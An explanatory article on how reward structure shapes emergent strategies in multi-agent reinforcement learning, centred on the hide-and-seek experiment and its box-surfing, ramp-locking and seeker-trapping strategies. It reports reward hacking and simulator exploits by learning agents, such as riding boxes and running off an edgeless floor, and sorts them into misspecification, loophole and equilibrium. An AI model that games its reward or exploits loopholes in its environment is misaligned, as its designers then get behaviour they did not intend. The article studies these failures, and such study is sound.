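# How Reward Structure Produces Emergent and Unintended Strategies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

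## Rewards, learning agents and games

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each program, called an agent, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The designers choose the rewards but not the behaviour, which can differ greatly from what they had in mind when several agents learn at once. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, rewarded teams of simulated agents only for hiding or for finding the hiders, and the agents used the boxes and ramps around them in ways that surprised the researchers. Understanding this experiment and related work requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning and from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

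### A single learner

Suppose a robot in a simulated warehouse has to carry parcels from the shelves to a loading dock. At each time step the world is in some state *s*, which consists of the positions of the robot, the shelves and the parcels. The robot takes an action *a*, such as driving forward or lifting, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function written by the designers then returns a number *r*, perhaps 1 when a parcel reaches the dock and 0 otherwise. The robot chooses its actions using a policy π(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. A robot with one camera cannot observe the whole state, so its policy has to work from partial observations, ideally with some memory of earlier ones.

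A policy tuned only to the next reward would never fetch anything, since most steps of a delivery earn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward is worth now. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The designers specify the discount, and it shapes the agent's behaviour even though few people would list it among the agent's goals.

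A policy-gradient method improves the policy by letting the agent act for a whole episode, recording the return that followed each action, and then adjusting the network's parameters θ. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the adjustment for step *k* is proportional to *G*ₖ ∇log π(*a*ₖ | *s*ₖ). The second factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action *a*ₖ more probable in state *s*ₖ, and the first sets how far they move. A positive return makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Most versions first subtract a baseline, typically the return the agent can expect from that state, so that an action becomes more likely only if its return was better than expected. Over many episodes, the agent learns to repeat actions that tend to precede high returns, whether or not the designers intended them, because the update has no term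 for the designers' intentions. The hide-and-seek agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization, a later and more stable method related to REINFORCE.

If the reward arrives only at the dock, the robot has almost nothing to reinforce at the start, because it moves more or less at random and almost never completes a delivery. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide learning towards the wanted behaviour, such as a small bonus for picking a parcel up. These extra rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. He also describes a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designers give every state a score Φ(*s*), and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Entering a high-scoring state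 then earns a bonus, but leaving it brings a penalty of about the same size. Over a whole episode these terms cancel up to a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

### Several learners

With more than one robot in the warehouse, the standard model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has these components:

- *n*, the number of agents, with *i* standing for any one of them;
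- *S*, the set of states the world can be in;
- *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, the set of actions open to each agent (the actions that all agents take at one step form the joint action **a**);
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**), the probability that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, one reward function per agent, where *R*ᵢ(*s*, **a**, *s*′) is what agent *i* receives for that transition;
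- γ, the discount factor;
- μ(*s*), the probability that an episode starts in state *s*.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that the model includes two older models as special cases. When *n* = 1, it reduces to the single robot's problem. When there is only one state, it becomes a matrix game, which is a table of payoffs such as the one for rock-paper-scissors.

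The joint action appears in both *T* and *R*ᵢ, and this is where the trouble starts. Say two robots share a narrow aisle, and the first gets through only when the second stays out. Early in training the second robot enters one time in ten, so the first succeeds nine times in ten and its policy shifts towards the aisle. Later the second robot has found the same shortcut and enters eight times in ten. Now the first succeeds only two times in ten. The aisle has not changed at all. From where agent *i* stands, the world follows the rule

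*T*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**) ∏ πⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *s*),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do and the product runs over those agents *j*. Their policies πⱼ sit inside the formula, so each time they learn something, agent *i* faces a different world. Researchers call such a world non-stationary.

An agent can ignore the other agents' learning and treat them as part of the environment, as many systems do. But its experience goes out of date as its opponents change. For a lone agent in a fixed world, policy-gradient methods provably reach at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. Murphy notes that in contests between two sides, the ordinary versions of these methods can oscillate instead.

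How the agents affect one another depends most on the reward structure, the rule that sets how much reward each agent receives for each outcome.

| Reward structure | How the rewards relate | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed (zero-sum) | One side gains exactly what the other loses: *R*₁ = −*R*₂ | Two friends playing cards for money |
| Shared (team) | All members of the group receive the same reward: *R*ᵢ = *R*ⱼ | Two people carrying a sofa upstairs |
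| Mixed-motive | Interests partly agree and partly conflict | Two drivers merging into one lane: each would like to go first, neither wants a crash |

Many set-ups combine these. In hide-and-seek, teammates share a reward, while the two teams' rewards are opposed. Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but each must work out whether its own actions or a teammate's earned the points. Murphy calls this the multi-agent version of the credit assignment problem. A standard mixed-motive example is the Stag Hunt, which *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) turns into a two-player Markov game. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, while either can catch a hare without help.

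A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Both hunters chasing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both chasing hares, though that leaves both hunters worse off.

A game may also have no good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, with Murphy's numbers, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and three years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve three years each, two more than if both had stayed silent.

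Self-play means training an agent against, or together with, copies or earlier versions of itself. The learner always has a partner or opponent of about its own level, and nobody has to build one by hand. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a known weakness of the method. A learner that practises only against its latest version may forget how to beat older ones, so strategies abandoned long ago start to work against it again. Successful systems therefore tend to keep many varied past versions as opponents.

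The same paper introduced the term autocurriculum for the sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another as each adapts, without anyone having to design them. When one agent changes strategy, the other agent's best reply changes too. Once the other agent has learned that reply, the first has a new problem to solve.

The exercises don't necessarily get harder, though. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player drifts towards rock, the other learns to play paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. The pair can repeat this cycle forever without learning anything new. Leibo and colleagues expect an autocurriculum between rivals to approach an equilibrium in games with few strategies, but in games with a huge number of them, such as chess and Go, self-play does seem able to keep producing new ones.

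### Emergent strategies and unintended ones

A strategy is emergent if the reward does not name it and it arises from learning and interaction. Much of the value of reinforcement learning comes from such strategies. If the warehouse robots learn to keep right in the aisles without a reward term for doing so, the designers will welcome the result. Leibo and colleagues mention AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play and surprised human players by sacrificing pieces for a better position. Nobody had programmed those sacrifices, but they won games through good chess, which is what the designers wanted.

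An unintended strategy is an emergent strategy that earns reward in a way the designers did not want or foresee. The label depends as much on the designers' expectations as on the agents' behavior, so people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. It is easier to agree on where a strategy came from, and there are three sources to distinguish.

A reward is misspecified when it gives a high score to an outcome the designers did not want. For example, the warehouse designers might award a point each time the dock scanner registers a parcel, because a scan normally means a delivery. Two robots could then learn to pass a single parcel back and forth under the scanner all day. The simulator would be working as planned and awarding points correctly, but the other parcels would stay on the shelves. Researchers often call this reward hacking, a term that also has a formal definition in the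 theoretical literature. Murphy's ball-tapping soccer player is another example of misspecification, caused by a shaping term that was meant to help.

An environment loophole is an action that the simulator or surrounding system permits although its designers assumed it was impossible or out of bounds. Suppose the designers fix the reward so that it counts only parcels that leave the building, but their simulator checks for collisions only once per step. A robot at full speed can be in front of a shelf at one check and behind it at the next, so the robots learn to drive straight through the shelves. The reward now correctly counts parcels that leave the building, but in a real warehouse the same policy would make the robots crash into the shelves. Baker and colleagues found a loophole of this type when their seekers began to ride on top of boxes, which the simulator's movement rules allowed.

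An unwanted equilibrium is a stable pattern among agents that is bad by the designers' standard, although each agent's reward is as intended. For example, ten warehouse robots might each be rewarded for their own deliveries and have two routes to the dock. A trip through the short aisle takes 5 seconds multiplied by the number of robots using it, so 50 seconds with all ten. The longer route always takes 52 seconds. Even with no bugs, all ten robots settle on the aisle, because any robot that switched alone would lose two seconds per trip. If five robots took each route, and they swapped from time to time, the average trip would take 38.5 seconds.

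In a warehouse with one owner, the jam can fairly be called misspecification, since under a shared reward for total deliveries, crowding would lower every robot's reward. But if the ten robots belong to ten rival firms, each robot's reward matches its firm's goal of getting its own parcels delivered, and no single designer can change all ten rewards.

A single case can have more than one source. Suppose the simulator lets a robot knock parcels off a rival's tray, which the designers had assumed impossible. Once a few robots do it, the others lose parcels unless they do it too, and soon all ten do it and deliver less than before. The behavior began with a loophole but persists because it is an equilibrium. The right fix depends on the source. Patching the simulator would stop the knocking but not the jam in the aisle. To fix the jam, the designers would have to change the routes or how one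 robot's reward depends on the others.

The warehouse examples are invented and can only illustrate the definitions. The evidence on real learning agents begins with a closely observed hide-and-seek experiment, followed by theory that works out what rewards and learning rules imply under stated assumptions. In controlled simulations, researchers can change the reward and observe how behaviour changes. Data on sellers that use pricing algorithms come from real markets, where researchers lack that control. The newest evidence comes from experiments and incidents involving agents built on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

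## The hide-and-seek experiment and its six strategies

Baker and colleagues ran their experiment at OpenAI and built the game in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid bodies move and collide. Each episode is one game, with one to three hiders and one to three seekers on a square floor. The floor also has fixed walls and rooms, along with boxes and ramps that both teams can move. The layout and team sizes change from game to game.

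An agent can move across the floor, turn, and drag an object directly in front of it or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so seekers cannot move a box that a hider has locked. Each agent receives the positions and speeds of other agents and objects rather than camera images, but only for those in front of it and in its line of sight. It also receives a ring of distance readings.

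A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 40%, or 96 steps, are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and the hiders can run away or rearrange objects.

### The reward

The reward has four rules:

- In a scored step with every hider out of sight, each hider gets +1 and each seeker −1.
- In a scored step with at least one hider in a seeker's view, each hider gets −1 and each seeker +1.
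- During the preparation phase everybody gets 0.
- An agent that goes too far outside the play area gets −10.

None of the reward rules involves a box, a ramp or a lock. The −10 penalty keeps agents in the play area and was added after early versions of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the floor in those versions had no edge, and hiders ran away for good. Because teammates share their reward, none of the hiders gets the point if any of them is seen.

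The arithmetic of one game shows why objects matter even though the reward leaves them out. With 96 of the 240 steps unscored, 144 count. Suppose the hiders stay out of sight for the first 100 of these and a seeker then keeps one of them in view for the last 44. Leaving the discount aside, each hider's return is 100 − 44 = 56, and each seeker's is −56. In general, hiders who are out of sight for *h* scored steps get

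*h* − (144 − *h*) = 2*h* − 144,

so every extra step out of sight is worth two points.

Hiders who stay in the open and are seen for half the scored steps end up with a return of 0. If they shut themselves in a room before the seekers can move, and no seeker gets in, they score the full 144. The seekers outside lose 144 each, however fast they run. If one seeker uses a ramp to get over the wall after 60 scored steps and keeps the hiders in view from then on, the hiders' return falls to −24 and the seekers' rises to 24. Using the ramp therefore gains each seeker 168 points compared with staying outside, even though the reward has no term for ramp use.

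All the building happens during the preparation phase, when the reward is zero, so the agents have to value points that are still far off. The discount factor was 0.998, which makes a point that arrives 96 steps later worth about 0.83 of a point now. With the more usual 0.99, it would be worth about 0.38, and the agents would have much less incentive to build.

### How the agents learned

The agents trained by self-play, without seeing any human games. In the main experiments, all hiders and seekers shared the same network parameters, but each acted only on its own observations and its own memory of the game. OpenAI notes that it had already used the same infrastructure and algorithms to train agents for the video game Dota 2 and to control a robot hand, so the strategies did not depend on a learning method invented for this experiment.

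The learning method, Proximal Policy Optimization, adjusts the policy after each batch of games, as REINFORCE does, but limits how far one batch can push it. Let *A* be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better things went than expected, and let ρ be the new probability of that action divided by the old one. The method raises the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

where "clip" keeps ρ within a narrow band, for example between 0.8 and 1.2 when ε is 0.2. Once an action that did well has become 20% more likely, the same batch offers no reason to make it more likely still. This matters in a game against other learners, where a policy that lurches after one lucky batch can lose much of what it knew.

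A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, which is used to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. During training, Baker and colleagues gave this network the whole state of the game, including everything hidden from the agent whose prospects it was estimating. For example, a hider crouching behind a box may be about to lose 80 points because a seeker is dragging a ramp towards it from the other side. An estimate based only on the hider's view would not anticipate the loss, and the update might penalize whatever the hider was doing at the time. A value function that has the ramp's position has already lowered its estimate. The policy never receives this extra information, and the value network is not used after training.

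Take a hider early in training that blunders about, grabs a box and happens to leave it in a doorway. The value function had expected a return of, say, −60 from such a start, and the team finishes with +20. The advantage is large, so every action along the way becomes a little more likely, including the pointless ones. Over thousands of games the pointless actions turn up about as often before bad results as before good ones, and their effects cancel. Grabbing the box near the doorway keeps turning up before good results. (The numbers are invented, the mechanism is the one described above.)

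### From running away to riding boxes

At first the agents moved at random, and then the hiders learned to run away and the seekers learned to chase them. This first strategy involved no objects. It put pressure on the hiders in particular, because they had nowhere to go on an open floor once the seekers could follow them well.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build barriers by pushing boxes into doorways or dragging several together against a wall, then locking them in place. Chasing was now of little use to the seekers because they could no longer see the hiders. They needed a way past barriers they couldn't move or unlock.

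Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and drop inside. The long wait is not surprising, because moving a ramp earns the seekers nothing unless they get it close enough to the wall and then climb it. They have to complete the whole sequence by accident a fair number of times before there is much to reinforce. Once they had learned it, a solid fort was no longer enough for the hiders, whose policy also had to change so that the ramps were out of reach before the seekers could move.

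The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during preparation and lock them there. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* shows a variant in which the hiders took the ramps into the fort with them. One likely reason they learned so quickly is that they could already grab, drag and lock other objects.

After about 110 million games, the seekers had lost the only tool that could get them over a wall. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the four strategies so far had surprised Baker and colleagues, who had even predicted the forts. They thought they had seen every strategy the game could produce, but they let the training continue.

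After around 380 million total games, the seekers got back into the hiders' shelter. The hiders had locked the ramps in place, but seekers could still climb them. A seeker would move a loose box next to a locked ramp at the edge of the play area, climb the ramp and step onto the box, which was too high to mount from the floor. Then it would grab the box while standing on it and travel across the floor to the shelter, where it could look over the wall. The researchers called this box surfing.

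A person standing on a real crate can't push it forward, because their feet push back on it just as hard. Moving both requires an outside force, normally from the floor. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent isn't touching the ground. Grabbing an object ties it to the agent, so an agent that stands on a box, holds it and "walks" moves forward and takes the box with it.

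The loophole was in the simulator, and the reward worked as intended by giving seekers points for seeing hiders. In their collection of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna and colleagues also class it as an exploit of the environment rather than of the objective. It is fair to call the behaviour a failure, as a roboticist who wanted policies that work on real crates would, or to find it exciting, as Baker told Quanta Magazine the team did. Baker said the team had not expected it, and the article presents it as a more inventive use of tools than the programmers had imagined.

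The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well, before the seekers could move, which left the seekers nothing to ride. Quanta Magazine reports that this strategy appeared after about 458 million games. Box surfing had emerged some 270 million games after ramp defence, more than twice as long as the first four strategies took together. Anyone who had stopped training when the behaviour looked settled would have reported only four strategies and concluded that the hiders' fort was secure.

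### Telling the stages apart

Baker and colleagues tracked what happened to the objects because the reward curve alone would not have revealed this sequence. When two teams have opposed rewards, a flat curve can mean that both are improving at the same pace or that both have stopped learning. Fort building increased box movement and the number of locked boxes during preparation, while ramp use increased ramp movement once the seekers were free. Box surfing slightly increased box movement during the scored phase. The two defences increased the numbers of ramps and boxes locked by the end of preparation.

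*AutoDIME* (2022) uses similar signs in a smaller version of the game with two hiders and two seekers. A rise in the distance the ramp travels indicates ramp use, and a rise in the distance it travels during preparation indicates ramp defence. OpenAI acknowledges that such measures show how far an object moved but not in which direction. Somebody still has to watch the games to know that a ramp went to a wall and not into a corner, so the count of six depends partly on human judgement.

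In the last stage, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered an effective strategy, surf defence. Baker and colleagues suggest that teams of one or two hiders often could not lock every box within the 96 steps they had, and a single unlocked box is enough for a seeker to ride.

Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The gains may be small partly because each game has a limited number of boxes. The figures are consistent with a division of labour that nobody rewarded directly, but they don't establish one, since three agents acting independently would probably also lock more boxes than one.

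Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the first four stages in *SRL*. They used the same environment settings, policy network and learning parameters on their own training system, and saw running and chasing, box locking, ramp use and ramp locking appear in the same order. These stages are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's software. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu co-wrote both papers, and it provides no evidence about box surfing because it ends at ramp locking.

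### Competition compared with curiosity

Competition can lead an agent to learn behaviors that the reward function doesn't explicitly specify. Intrinsic motivation, often called curiosity, can do the same by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that are new to it. Baker and colleagues tested curiosity in the same environment to see whether competition produced anything that curiosity did not.

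Their main comparison was with count-based exploration, in which the agent counts how often it has been in each state, *N*(*s*), and typically receives a bonus of 1/√*N*(*s*). The first visit to a state earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1, which encourages the agent to seek states it has visited less often. The researchers chose what counted as the same state. In the simplest version, they counted only the boxes' positions on the floor, which gave the agent a direct reason to push boxes to new places. In the fullest version, they counted everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. They also tried random network distillation, which gives the agent a bonus when one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, as tends to happen in unfamiliar situations.

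The curious agents moved boxes in the simplest version, but without any visible purpose. The more information the state included, the less they interacted with the objects. An agent that counts positions, angles and speeds can keep finding new states just by moving and turning, which is easier than pushing a box. Even an agent that does push boxes has no reason to prefer a closed shelter to any other arrangement it hasn't seen yet. Hide-and-seek gives hiders a reason to prefer the shelter, because they lose points when the wall has a gap.

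OpenAI concludes from this that competition will be the more scalable way to produce skills that people care about. The experiment supports the narrower claim that, in this environment, competition led to shelters and ramps and these particular forms of curiosity did not. But the researchers had provided objects that are useful for hiding and seeking, and then judged the results partly by how recognisable they were to a human observer. The curiosity reward gave agents no incentive to produce recognisable behaviour. The trend with growing state size is more informative because it doesn't depend on that judgement.

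### Did the agents learn to use tools in general?

Hiders learn to seal doorways with boxes, which may reflect a general skill with objects. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks. They trained the hide-and-seek network further on each task and compared it with two networks given the same training, one that had first trained on count-based exploration and one that started from random parameters. If the hide-and-seek agents had a general skill with objects, they should have had a clear head start.

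| Test | What the agent had to do | How the hide-and-seek network did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Stay in place, watch boxes move out of sight and predict how many went to one side | Slightly worse than the curiosity network |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
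| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as the random start, reached slightly more slowly |

The last row is surprising because the hiders had already built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. When the task was to shelter a cylinder, they learned it slightly more slowly than a network with no prior experience of moving boxes.

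The researchers also ran the tests on networks saved at different stages of hide-and-seek. Networks from later stages did better on the navigation tasks, which require memory, but performance on the two construction tasks had no clear relation to the stage. Agents that had mastered ramp defence were not noticeably better at placing boxes in these tasks than agents that had only just begun to build.

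Baker and colleagues think the agents had learned the skills, but that these were entangled with the rest of the policy. They think the small gains came from reusing the network's representations of objects and positions, which carry over fairly easily, while whole skills are harder to reuse. For example, the policy may store "drag the box here and lock it" in a form that works only when there are seekers to hide from and a preparation phase to do it in. This is a conjecture, and the tests cannot distinguish it from the simpler possibility that there was no general skill to reuse. The tests also allowed only limited further training. OpenAI says the agent could not use its building skill in other contexts when it had few samples to learn from, which leaves open what it might do with many more.

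Outside researchers raised the same doubt at the time. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of humans and other animals to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results suggest that the hide-and-seek agents were fitted to one niche. There is strong evidence that they used tools within the game, because they moved objects to where they were useful, in the right order, and changed what they did with them when the opponents changed. But there is little sign that they had learned anything general about boxes and ramps that they could use elsewhere.

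A recent variation shows that agents with very different prior knowledge can behave in much the same way. *AgentGarten* (2026) puts a pretrained AI model, which already has broad knowledge of objects and tools, into a game with one hider and one seeker. The model sees the scene only as generated first-person images and acts by writing short programs. After every round of five games, it adds written lessons to a collection that it can consult in the next round. Its hiders were building shelters by round 4, and its seekers were using ramps by round 10, after at most 50 games. *AgentGarten* warns against comparing this efficiency with the 100 million games of the original experiment, because its agents did not have to discover what a ramp is. The original agents started with no knowledge of ramps, but seekers in both experiments used them to get over walls. Video of a seeker doing this would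 not show which kind of agent it was, though testing it on a new task, such as the cylinder task, might.

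## What changed the strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues found the six strategies in one version of the game, with one training setup. They also trained agents with different walls, learning settings and rewards, and these variations serve as controlled tests of what the strategies depended on. In the main game the strategies appeared in a fixed order: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use, ramp defence, box surfing and surf defence. Most variations can therefore be compared by how far down this list the agents got.

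### Walls, teams and locks

In the main game, the team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls varied between episodes. The researchers removed this variation step by step while keeping the batch size the same.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
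| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With walls, neither team size nor the variety of boxes affected the number of strategies that emerged. A single hider and a single seeker went through all six, so the sequence doesn't need teamwork. Without walls, teams of up to three still got as far as ramp defence, but lone hiders mostly ran away and kept a box between themselves and the seeker.

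The likely reason is how much the hiders have to build. In one of the published example games, a lone hider locks both ramps and then closes off a shelter using two boxes and an interior wall. On an open floor, it would need at least three boxes and have the same 96 steps to place them. Three hiders can share that work, but a lone hider that can't finish a fort is better off with a shield it can carry.

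That variety helped at all is more surprising, since agents that face many different layouts have more to learn. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a hard exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Random layouts may make those actions easier to find. Sometimes a game starts with a box beside the only doorway of a small room, and a clumsy push is enough to block the doorway. Agents could learn in such games that a closed shelter is useful, then apply this to harder games. The comparison doesn't test this explanation, and a strategy could also be missing because training ended before it appeared.

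The comparison also removes the walls, so it can't separate the effect of having walls from the effect of having different walls each time. A simpler version of the game, called the quadrant environment, partly separates the two. Its interior walls stay put and enclose one room in a corner, and only the position of the room's one or two doorways changes. The agents still developed the first four strategies, so those at least don't require new walls in every game.

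In the quadrant environment, agents could lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders could not use their usual defence of locking the ramp. They still had the same reason to keep it away from the seekers, so they dragged it into the room with them and then blocked the doorways. In one game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

Locks also mattered in the main game, where agents needed drastically more experience when each had its own lock instead of a team lock. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes could have a similar effect. Neither adjustment changes the reward, and few designers would expect either to matter much.

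Such changes affected trained policies less than they affected the learning process. The researchers trained agents with one to three hiders and two ramps, then tested them without further training in games with four to six hiders or with three or four ramps. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, and hiders that had learned to deal with two ramps could cope fairly well with a third.

### Batch size and the value function

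Changes to the learning method also determined how far the agents got, although the rules and the reward stayed the same. The default network had 1.6 million parameters and learned from batches of 64,000 chunks of experience, each ten time steps long. It needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence, which took 34 hours. (The timeline for the main game puts ramp defence at about 110 million games, so these counts are only approximate.)

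With batches half that size, the agents needed only slightly more games. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never reached ramp defence.

A likely explanation is that small batches contain too few examples of rare successes. Suppose that one chunk in 10,000 shows a seeker getting a ramp to a wall and profiting from it. A batch of 64,000 chunks then contains six or seven such examples on average. A batch of 8,000 contains fewer than one, and nearly half of these batches contain none. The useful signal is the same on average, but the random variation around it is almost three times as large, and the update may push the policy in an unhelpful direction before the next example comes along. (The frequency of one in 10,000 is invented.)

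The other important setting was the information given to the value function. In the main experiments, it received the whole state of the game. Baker and colleagues also trained agents whose value function received only what the agent itself could observe. With the same amount of computation, these agents never progressed beyond ramp use.

This fits what ramp defence requires, because a hider in its fort can no longer see the ramp it locked, so a value function limited to the hider's view has to rely on memory. The experiment shows only that ramp defence didn't emerge in the time allowed, and a longer run might still have produced it.

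Agents with separate networks still learned all six strategies, but they needed more games than agents that shared one. The batch size and the value function, which are used only during training, changed which strategies appeared within the training budget, so the reward alone was not enough to predict whether the hiders would learn to lock the ramps.

### Food as a second reward

In another set of experiments, the researchers added a reward for food to test whether hiders would build their forts in a different place. They put five food pellets close together near the middle of the floor. Each pellet could give the hiders one shared point per time step, but only after the preparation phase, when every hider was out of sight and the food was close by and visible to them. A hider that ran to the food would therefore earn nothing once a seeker saw it.

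The hiders learned to build their forts around the food, as the researchers had hoped. The agents went through the first four strategies again. The amount of food eaten fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders began to build, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence. With five pellets in reach, hiders could earn five points a step from food, compared with one for hiding. The two teams' rewards were no longer strictly opposed, because the seekers lost nothing extra when the hiders ate.

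The next version had a single pellet, which disappeared when a hider came close and reappeared somewhere else in a central square. Three hiders and two seekers played on an open floor with eight elongated boxes. To keep eating safely, the hiders needed a fort large enough to contain every place where the food might appear. The result depended on the size of the square:

- With sides one-sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to build the large fort after about 15 billion samples of experience.
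- At one-fifth, they learned it after about 45 billion.
- At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

The food reward was the same each time. Going from one-fifth to one-quarter adds 25% to the length of wall the hiders need, and that was enough to stop the reward from affecting what they did. A small fort was the best they could build, perhaps because eight boxes were too few for the larger one or because they didn't have time to finish it.

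The hiders may also have been able to build the large fort but never learned to. Half of a large fort protects nobody, so a hider that starts one while its teammates build a small shelter gains nothing and may get the whole team caught. The hiders would then be like two hunters who both chase hares because neither can catch a stag alone. The small fort would be an unwanted equilibrium, even with a correct reward and no bug in the simulator. Baker and colleagues report only the strategy the hiders ended up with, which fits either explanation.

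### The food-protection game

The researchers then replaced the reward for hiding with one based entirely on food. They spread 50 pellets at random over a central square whose sides were two-thirds as long as those of the walled play area. When either of the two seekers collected a pellet, each seeker got 3 points and the pellet disappeared permanently. The three hiders received the negative of the seekers' reward and could use seven elongated boxes.

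Each game lasted 200 steps. Only the hiders could move during the first 100, the preparation phase. For the last 60, the hiders had to stand still while the seekers collected food, so whatever the hiders had built had to hold without their help. After the preparation phase, a hider also lost a point when it came too close to the outer wall, because the researchers wanted the hiders to stay near the food.

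After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to leave the food where it was and lock up the seekers. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build one large fort over as much of the food as possible, but they never did. During the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders found them, pushed them into a corner of the room and closed it off with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, waited until they were done and quickly brought a box, without blocking the others' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap secure. The researchers write that this "was completely surprising to us".

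In hindsight, trapping the seekers in a corner takes less wall than fencing off the food. A fort around all the food would have to enclose four-ninths of the floor, with walls more than two and a half times as long as one side of the room. In a corner, the room's walls form two sides of the enclosure, and two boxes can form the rest. The trap also protects every pellet, while a fort around half of the food leaves about 25 pellets outside, worth up to 75 points to each seeker.

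The researchers varied the wall penalty to see whether it would change this behaviour. The hiders built the trap every time, but the penalty changed how they built it and how long they took to learn it. Without any penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples, twice as fast as before, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. With the penalty in force throughout the game, learning the trap took 140 billion samples, and the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner.

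The trap counts as an unintended strategy because nobody foresaw it, but its source is harder to settle. The hiders were rewarded for keeping the seekers away from the food, and they did. However, the researchers had designed the game to encourage large, complex forts, and rewarding food protection turned out to be a poor way to get them. By that standard, the reward was misspecified. The trap could also be called a loophole, because the rule that froze the seekers did not stop anyone from moving them. Pushing players who have to stand still would be cheating in a playground game, but locking up the seekers is a sensible way to guard food. Misspecification is the better label, because the simulator worked as it should and a designer who only wanted the food protected would have nothing to repair.

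### Sorting the loopholes

Box surfing was one of several exploits of the simulator. The earliest appeared in versions where the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues, who collected such cases from across machine learning, describe how the hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall and run backwards forever, holding it up to block the seekers' view. The seekers could not counter this, so the hiders always won. The researchers then put walls around the play area and added the penalty for going too far outside it.

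This case could count as misspecification, because the designers gave full reward for an outcome they didn't want, or as a loophole, because they assumed the game would stay in one place. Dharna and colleagues admit that it fits either of their categories, and they classify it under the environment because the repair changed the world as well as the reward. The type of repair is a weak criterion, since the same flaw can often be repaired in either way. They say that one of their StarCraft cases, in which agents left the area where they had control, would have moved to the other category if the researchers had used a penalty.

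Endless running is best classed as a loophole. The reward for staying out of sight was a reasonable description of hiding and led to forts in a closed world, so the assumption that failed was about the space. The randomisation tests give this reading some support, because lone hiders again ran away behind boxes when the researchers removed the walls. Running away was also stable, since no seeker could do better by changing its own policy. But an unwanted equilibrium in the strict sense would remain after the designers had fixed every flaw in the world, and this one disappeared once the world was closed.

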